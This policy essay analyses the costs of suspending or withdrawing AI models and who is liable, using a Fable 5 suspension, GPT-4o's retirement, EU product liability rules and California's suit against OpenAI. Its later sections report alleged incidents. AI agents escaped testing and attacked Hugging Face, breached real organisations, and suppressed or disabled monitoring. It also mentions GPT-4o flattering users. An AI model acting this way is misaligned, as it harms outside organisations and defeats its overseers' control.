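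Quarterly sales don't show the loss either. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, which included the suspension, and 47% in the third, after Fable 5 returned. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's, and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data retention rules may also have contributed.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, so $56 billion is a reasonable guess for June. If Fable 5 had already brought in 11% of that, 18 days of sales would have been worth about $300 million. But customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus models cost half as much per output token. If they had all switched and used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have lost about $150 million, or less than 0.3% of a year's revenue. This rough estimate doesn't account for higher demand in launch week or customers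 who left for good.

Investors had more reason to worry about a repeat of the government's order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its revenue forecast for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, but cut the low end of its forecast for Anthropic's market value 90 days after its IPO from $750 billion to $627 billion. The low end recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These figures are one forecaster's estimates and don't measure actual losses.

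Customers had to do unpaid work. The National Law Review advised companies to find every tool that could call Fable 5, check whether other model names pointed to it, and consider whether a substitute needed new validation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5,000 companies each spent 120 hours on this at $100 an hour, it would cost them $60 million in total, none of which would appear in Anthropic's accounts.

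Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a trade site that cites Forbes for the refunds, adds that standard service agreements typically don't cover government-ordered suspensions. It also reports that some business customers had already built Fable 5 into code review and customer-facing applications. Those customers probably had to pay to replace it themselves.

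Research on ordinary software offers some guidance on reducing such costs. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites studies recommending that a provider mark an interface as outdated before removing it, warn developers in time and name a replacement. These studies don't estimate the cost of changing an AI model. A new model may accept the same requests but answer them differently, so a software team has to retest its product even if none of its code breaks. Published measurements of that work seem to be lacking.

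### GPT-4o and its users

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Protests followed within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so 15 days later. By then the model had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days, according to Wu.

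*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user who had treated GPT-4o as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Many others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. Posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights.

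Users in Japan reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning," an English-speaking user who missed a companion, and people who simply found the new model's reasoning worse.

Wu examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also asked whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions fairly. Both studies relied on posts with the protest's hashtag, so neither can show how many users suffered a serious loss. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. A survey of a random sample of GPT-4o's users, before and after the withdrawal, would have been much more informative.

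OpenAI (2026) justified the withdrawal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share applied to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, 500,000 people would have been affected. The percentage probably counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after August 2025, so the share among people who could choose it was probably higher.

OpenAI said users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and a choice of conversational styles, but it acknowledged that some users would be frustrated. GPT-4o remained in the API for developers, but Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that had tracked ChatGPT and left no fixed copy of its later form. So even users who could write their own software lost the model they knew.

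Institutions can get more time than individuals to move off an older model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how business and university workspaces can turn on selected older models for a limited time while they adapt. An individual who wrote a novel with GPT-4o had two weeks to make the change.

Users' strong attachment to a model does not prove that its developer should keep it. OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Losing the model suddenly can still hurt users, even if their attachment is unhealthy. A longer notice period and help with exporting conversations would have reduced that hurt without requiring OpenAI to keep GPT-4o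 indefinitely.

### Why a developer may stop too late

In the earlier invented example, a shutdown costs 60 units and averts 1,000 units of harm if the alarm is real. The shutdown is worthwhile for society if the chance that the alarm is real is above 6%.

Now suppose the developer bears 40 units of the cost of stopping, while users bear the other 20. If the harm occurs, the developer pays only 200 units, because some victims never learn what caused their loss and others can't prove it. The developer gains from stopping only if the chance of harm exceeds 40/200, or 20%.

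| Chance that the alarm is real | Society's gain from stopping | Developer's gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −30 | −34 |
| 10% | 40 | −20 |
| 25% | 190 | 10 |

When the probability of harm is between 6% and 20%, a developer that considers only its own losses keeps running a model it should stop. This happens because the developer bears two-thirds of the cost of stopping but only a fifth of the harm. If it bore the same share of both, even a small one, its threshold for stopping would be 6%.

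Managers may also care about people outside the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This requirement gives its directors a legal reason to count some of the harm the company would not have to pay for, but it doesn't specify how much. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

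### Why a developer or regulator may stop too early

A developer can also stop too early if users bear most of the cost. Suppose the model is old and the developer could earn nearly as much by running a newer one on the same servers, so it bears only 5 of the 60 units that stopping costs. If it would still pay 200 units if the harm occurred, it gains from stopping whenever the chance of harm is above 2.5%. At 4%, stopping averts 40 units of expected harm but costs 60, most of which users bear.

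An official deciding whether to order a shutdown faces a similar imbalance. The public would blame the official for a disaster, but is less likely to notice the products that a needless shutdown interrupted. If the official gives the disaster a weight of 500 and the disruption from a shutdown a weight of 10, an order seems justified when the probability of disaster is above 2%. Political pressure can also discourage a shutdown, for example if a government fears losing an AI race or depends on the company for its own work.

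A needless order can also affect models it does not cover. Fortune (2026) reported after the Fable 5 suspension that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, and that foreign customers might turn to domestic suppliers. Some of that caution could be useful if it led OpenAI to test more. But companies may report fewer jailbreaks if they conclude that a report can shut down a product for weeks.

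### Instruments that shift the costs

Making a developer pay more can delay a shutdown if the payment adds to its cost of stopping. In the invented example, full refunds would move the users' 20 units of loss onto the developer. It would then bear all 60 units of the cost of stopping but still only 200 units of the harm, so its threshold for stopping would rise from 20% to 30%. Refunds would be fairer to users, but the developer would wait even longer before stopping a dangerous model. Making it pay for more of the harm would lower the threshold.

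| Instrument | Who pays | Main incentive | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The developer, which keeps old models running | Plan retirements early | OpenAI's and Anthropic's model retirements |
| Mandatory fallback | Deployers, then their customers | Prepare for a shutdown | EU rules for financial firms |
| Refunds | The developer | Avoid interruptions, even justified ones | Fable 5 subscriptions; EU air travel |
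| Insurance | Developers and deployers, through premiums | Take more care if premiums reflect risk, less if they don't | US nuclear power |
| Bonds | The developer, which sets money aside | Prevent harm that would forfeit the money | US coal mining |
| Fees for the regulator | Developers | Review models quickly and competently | US drug approval |
| Compensation after a mistaken order | Taxpayers | Check the evidence before an order | Livestock destroyed to control disease |

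Advance notice helps users when a retirement is planned, but in an emergency they need a fallback. If fallbacks cut users' losses in the example from 20 units to 5, the total cost of stopping falls to 45 and society's threshold to 4.5%, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. A small clinic would find such a duty expensive, so lawmakers could limit it to services where an outage endangers people and help small providers pay.

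Under EU rules from 2004, airlines must offer passengers a refund or another flight after any cancellation, but they owe no further compensation if extraordinary circumstances caused it. AI developers could likewise refund the unused part of a subscription after any shutdown and pay more only if their own carelessness made the shutdown necessary. Because developers could save on refunds by delaying a shutdown, an industry fund could pay the refunds when a developer stops a model promptly after a credible alarm.

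**Insurance.** Insurers can make cover conditional on monitoring, written triggers and shutdown drills, but a policy without these conditions can make the problem worse. If insurance covers 150 of the developer's 200 units of harm, the developer bears 50, and its threshold rises to 80%. Premiums that depend on the developer's conduct would counter this, but insurers have little loss history to base them on.

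The available cover is also small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, against possible claims in the billions, and was considering self-insurance. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to the article, AI insurance is likely to develop as cyber insurance did, with insurers first excluding the risk from general policies and then offering specialised cover.

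Insurers had already filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some specialised policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A hospital with such a policy could therefore lose its cover when it switched to an unfamiliar fallback model during a shutdown, unless the policy also named that model.

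The US nuclear power industry offers a model for insuring losses too large for one company. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than its operator's insurance covers. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. But the law caps their total liability, so victims or taxpayers could still bear the worst losses. A similar pool for AI developers would spread the cost less widely because there are only a few frontier developers.

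A developer could post a bond, which is money that an independent holder would pay to victims after serious harm. This helps most if the developer would otherwise run out of money. If a bond raised the developer's share of the harm in the example from 200 to 600, the developer's threshold would fall to about 6.7%, close to society's 6%. US coal companies have to guarantee that they can pay to restore the land they mine, but regulators let some large ones rely on their own finances instead of setting money aside. Several of these went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which left the guarantees in doubt. An AI bond should therefore consist of cash or a guarantee from someone else. A large bond would favour rich developers, so its size should depend on the model's abilities and planned release.

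Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that fund reviewers, and reviews have become faster. Critics worry that the agency now depends on the companies it regulates. A fee that doesn't depend on the outcome of a review would reduce this risk. As a rough estimate, 50 reviewers at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Anthropic earned that much about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

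**Compensation after a mistaken order.** The US government pays farmers for poultry it destroys to control bird flu, which encourages them to report outbreaks. A commercial farm that has had an outbreak must now pass a biosecurity audit before it can claim for another. A similar scheme for AI could pay only developers that had reported the problem promptly and kept their safeguards working.

Compensation also affects the official who gives the order. In the earlier example, if the agency had to pay part of the compensation from its own budget, and the official therefore weighted the cost at 30 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 2% to 6%. A larger payment could make the official too reluctant to give the order. An independent reviewer should therefore judge the order by the evidence available when the official gave it, since even a well-founded alarm can turn out to be false. The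 scheme should also pay deployers and users. If it paid only the developer, a company in Legion's position would still have to pay to replace the model.

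## Who is responsible

Responsibility can mean a duty to act, accountability, or liability, and different people can hold each one. A duty to act is an obligation to do something, such as restrict a model. Accountability is an obligation to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for damage. Compensating the victims of a harmful model therefore does not settle who should have stopped it.

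Suppose an app that advises patients on their medicines runs on a hosted frontier model. On Monday, the developer learns that the model sometimes recommends double the correct dose. It leaves the model online, and on Thursday a patient takes a double dose and falls ill. The engineer on call may have had a duty to restrict the model on Monday. The chief executive should have to explain why it was still running on Thursday, and the company may have to pay the patient. It might also have to pay someone who fell ill on Sunday, before anyone knew of the fault and so had a duty to act.

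Courts have not settled how far a developer's duty to act extends. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a suit over a mass school shooting, in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Closing an account only restricts its user, so the case raises the question whether a developer must also warn others.

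### Who should act, explain and pay

The two tables propose an allocation based on what each party can control and know. They do not describe current law.

| Party | Duty in a rollout | Duty in a restriction | Duty in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hold back a model that fails a gate | Limit the users or abilities that cause harm | End access and stop every copy it runs |
| Cloud provider | Admit only the approved audience | Apply the limits on its own service | Stop its copies and confirm this |
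| Deployer | Test the model in its own product | Pass the limits on to its users | Switch to its fallback |
| Outside tester | Isolate its tests and report its findings | Report any bypass immediately | Stop its tests and give up access |
| User | Follow the terms | Not evade the limits | Stop using any copy it holds |
| Government | Finish any review on time | Order the narrowest measure that works | Give reasons, and end the order when the danger has passed |

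| Party | What it should explain | What it should pay for | Gap in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Each release, restriction and shutdown, and any decision not to act | Harm from a model it could have repaired or withdrawn | No US state law on frontier models requires withdrawal |
| Cloud provider | Any access outside the approved stage, and delays in applying limits or stopping copies | Harm from access it should have prevented or ended | Its duties depend mostly on private contracts |
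| Deployer | Its choice of use, its response to new limits and its lack of a fallback | Harm from its own product | Small deployers may be unable to pay |
| Outside tester | The set-up of its tests, and any delay in reporting or stopping | Damage from its own carelessness | Victims may not know who ran the test |
| User | Its own use of the model, including any evasion of limits or use after a shutdown | Deliberate or careless misuse | Victims often cannot identify the user |
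| Government | Its reviews, its orders and its failures to act | Losses from an order without a reasonable basis | Immunity blocks many claims |

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Once its postponed rules on them apply, sellers will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall non-compliant systems, and deployers will have to suspend a system they have reason to think dangerous.

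### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so it stays under the old rules unless OpenAI modifies it substantially, which would count as a new launch according to a recital in the directive.

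An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product even if users reach it over a network. If the medicines app is defective because of the model inside it, the patient can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's developer.

The developer could argue that a wrong dose is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper with a wrong health tip was not a defective product. But a newspaper does not compute a separate answer for each reader, and another recital says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot is more like the newspaper or the product described in that recital.

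A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the Directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as this is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control while it can supply updates, so a hosted model stays within its developer's control while it is online. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes this as a softening of the old approach, which judged a product as it was when it went on sale.

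The rules are less clear for open-weight models. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for this exclusion. It would then be liable for defects already in the weights when it published them. It would have a better defence if it had published a repaired version that the user had not installed.

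**The burden of proof.** If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the model works. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

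### A developer that could have withdrawn its model

The Directive makes it expensive to leave a faulty model online, though it contains no duty to withdraw one. The developer in the example could not defend itself against Thursday's claim by saying that the fault appeared after launch or that nobody could have discovered it. It could not rely on a liability cap in its terms either, because the Directive forbids such caps against injured people. The developer would owe just as much if a criminal had exploited the fault to hurt the patient.

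Withdrawing the model on Monday would have prevented Thursday's injury but not Sunday's. Against a claim for Sunday's injury, the developer could try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer does not help its defence by failing to look for faults. Member states can exclude this defence for certain products.

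Withdrawing a model can lead to a legal claim even when the withdrawal is justified. Under one recital, a product that relies on an internet connection could be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. By the same reasoning, an app could be defective if it endangers patients when its model is withdrawn, which would give the app's maker a reason to prepare a fallback.

The Directive does not cover many of the losses described in earlier sections. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and purely economic loss. Hugging Face could not have used it to claim for the July break-in, nor could a company that lost business when Fable 5 went offline.

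### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, says one of these policies was the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

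In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

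The nuisance claim lets the state seek a remedy for a danger to the public without first proving each victim's loss. Courts have disagreed about how far such claims can go. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the conditions that led to the attack. The complaint alleges that the danger continues and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Those incidents were not necessarily attacks on outsiders.

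Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and give up the related profits. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted misleading statements to customers instead, the total could be much larger. The profits will be hard to calculate because an internal test earns nothing directly. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more than the money.

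OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its work with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has ruled on these allegations.

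The complaint also says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says an internal alert led it to begin stopping the runs the day before it realized they were connected to Hugging Face. If OpenAI did detect part of the problem itself, it can more easily argue that its monitoring worked, though late.

Other states have demanded an explanation without suing over the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, describes a demand by a group of 15 states. Such a demand lets states seek accountability without having to prove damage.

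### What a voluntary accord leaves enforceable

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.

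The accord covers accountability better than liability. The board committee receives reports and must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord promises nothing to victims. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so one company's evaluator could accept what another's would reject. Cloud providers are another gap. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies run copies of other developers' models.

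Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". But other laws can make parts of it enforceable. If a company tells customers that an outside evaluator has approved its controls when none has, a state could sue it for deception, as Bonta has done over OpenAI's own assurances. Investors could sue over a similar false statement in a prospectus. In a negligence case, a victim could cite the accord as evidence of what careful developers do. And if a large developer copies the promises into its safety framework, California can fine it for breaking them.

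The accord has had some effect. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI could still legally end such work when the contracts expire.

A binding agreement would give officials more power. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI signed one with Bonta when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

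### A contractor's test reaches real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to an ITPro headline, misconfigurations by Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Public reports do not show what each contract required, so the following allocation of responsibility applies to such tests in general.

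The contractor has a duty to isolate the test, and the developer has a duty to check that isolation before it supplies a model with its safeguards off. Either should stop the test as soon as it sees the model reach a real company. The developer is accountable for choosing the contractor and supplying the model, even if it never saw the faulty setting.

Under US law, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but inherently dangerous work is an exception. Having a model practise cyberattacks without safeguards is a plausible example. The exception matters because a contractor may be too small to pay for the damage. If the damage is $100 million and the contractor has $10 million in assets and insurance, victims who can sue only the contractor recover at most 10%.

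The developer should compensate the victims in full and then recover a share from a careless contractor. Recovering the whole share might drive small testing contractors out of business, so the contract could cap it unless the contractor acted recklessly. A cap weakens the contractor's reason to take care, but the developer can partly offset this by inspecting the set-up.

### A deployer ignores a withdrawal notice

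The developer of a hosted model can end a deployer's access. If it sends the deployer a notice on Monday but leaves access open until Friday, the notice shouldn't excuse it from responsibility for harm in between, because it could have prevented that harm.

The case is harder if the deployer runs a licensed copy on its own servers. The deployer has the duty to stop the model and must explain any failure to do so. Under the Directive, the developer may still owe compensation for a defect that was already in the model, because another party's failure to act does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. If the deployer sells the model as part of its own product, the two can be jointly liable, and a developer that has paid can seek a share from the deployer. A hospital that only uses the model is not a manufacturer, so the developer would have to rely on its contract or national negligence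 law to recover a share from the hospital.

A deployer may also keep using a withdrawn model without knowing it. After the Fable 5 order, National Law Review advised companies to check whether a vendor could still route requests to a suspended model. It also suggested keeping records of when access ended and what, if anything, replaced the model. Such records could show whether a deployer ignored the notice or tried to comply.

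### A regulator makes a mistake

Suppose a regulator orders a model offline because of a false report, and the shutdown delays a patient's treatment. The regulator should have to explain what evidence it had and whether it considered a narrower order. The patient may still be unable to get compensation from the regulator, because the US government is generally immune from damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions, even when they abuse that discretion.

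The European Commission can be liable only for a sufficiently serious breach of law. A court annulled the Commission's 2001 decision to block the merger of Schneider Electric and Legrand, two French electrical companies. Yet in 2009 the Court of Justice refused Schneider compensation for most of its loss.

The developer has a defence under the Product Liability Directive if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. That defence is weaker if the developer did more than the order required. An American who lost access to Fable 5 in June could blame Anthropic, because the order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could reply that it had no reliable way to obey more narrowly. Regulators could prevent such disputes by stating in the order whether a full shutdown is an acceptable way to comply.

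### Strict liability or negligence?

A victim suing for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, but a victim still has to prove that the product was defective, which depends on how much safety the public can expect.

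In the earlier invented example, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real is above 6%. A court that knew this would find a developer negligent for ignoring an alarm with a 10% chance of being real, but not one with a 4% chance. A developer that had to pay for all the harm under strict liability would also shut down above 6%, so in this ideal case both rules lead to the same decision. But if an ignored 4% alarm turns out to be real, the victims bear the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability.

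Negligence and strict liability can also lead to different decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose a model would earn its developer 30 units and cause 50 units of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. The developer would release the model under negligence, because it would pay for none of that harm, but not under strict liability, because it would pay for all of it. If users gained another 40 units that the developer could not charge for, the release would benefit society by 20 units, but strict liability would still prevent it. This is a serious objection to strict liability for models that, for example, find flaws in free software.

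One argument for strict liability is that courts would struggle to decide what care was reasonable when safety methods change within months and the developer holds most of the evidence. This is a better argument than the one in a recital to the Directive, which describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. Insurance and compensation funds can also share risk.

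Strict liability seems best suited to physical injuries caused by a model that its developer controls. The developer can withdraw the model and include the expected cost of injuries in its price. A negligence standard is better for outside testers, because strict liability could discourage them from looking for faults.

### Does liability discourage early disclosure?

Liability can discourage a developer from reporting a fault, because a report that helps others avoid harm also helps victims learn whom to sue. Suppose a fault has already caused 100 units of harm and will cause another 300 if the developer stays silent, or 50 if it warns customers. Victims recover 20% of the total harm without a warning and 60% with one, so the developer pays 80 units if it stays silent and 90 if it warns customers. It saves 10 units by staying silent, although a warning would avert 250 units of harm. An expected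 penalty of more than 10 units for concealment would reverse that incentive.

Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for faults, because a company that knows of a fault has a harder time claiming that continued use was reasonable. Strict liability reduces that incentive, but a company may still want to keep victims from learning what caused their harm.

In California's suit, Bonta relies on what OpenAI told his office about losing control of agents. He also cites the company's October disclosure that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers might conclude that they should disclose less, but that carries a legal risk, because he also faults OpenAI for withholding details.

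Existing law only partly protects companies from having recalls, updates, repairs and incident reports used against them. Under the Directive, a recall or an update does not by itself establish that the earlier product was defective. US federal courts generally exclude later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect, but California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's similar rule did not apply to strict product liability. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but this does not stop the attorney general from using them.

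Aviation offers stronger protection. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, but victims can still use other evidence.

An AI law could likewise stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report to prove fault, provided the developer filed it on time and included all known facts. The protection should cover the report and its analysis but not the underlying logs; otherwise, a developer could hide evidence by attaching it to a report. Victims would keep their right to compensation, and regulators could still use the report to order an urgent restriction.
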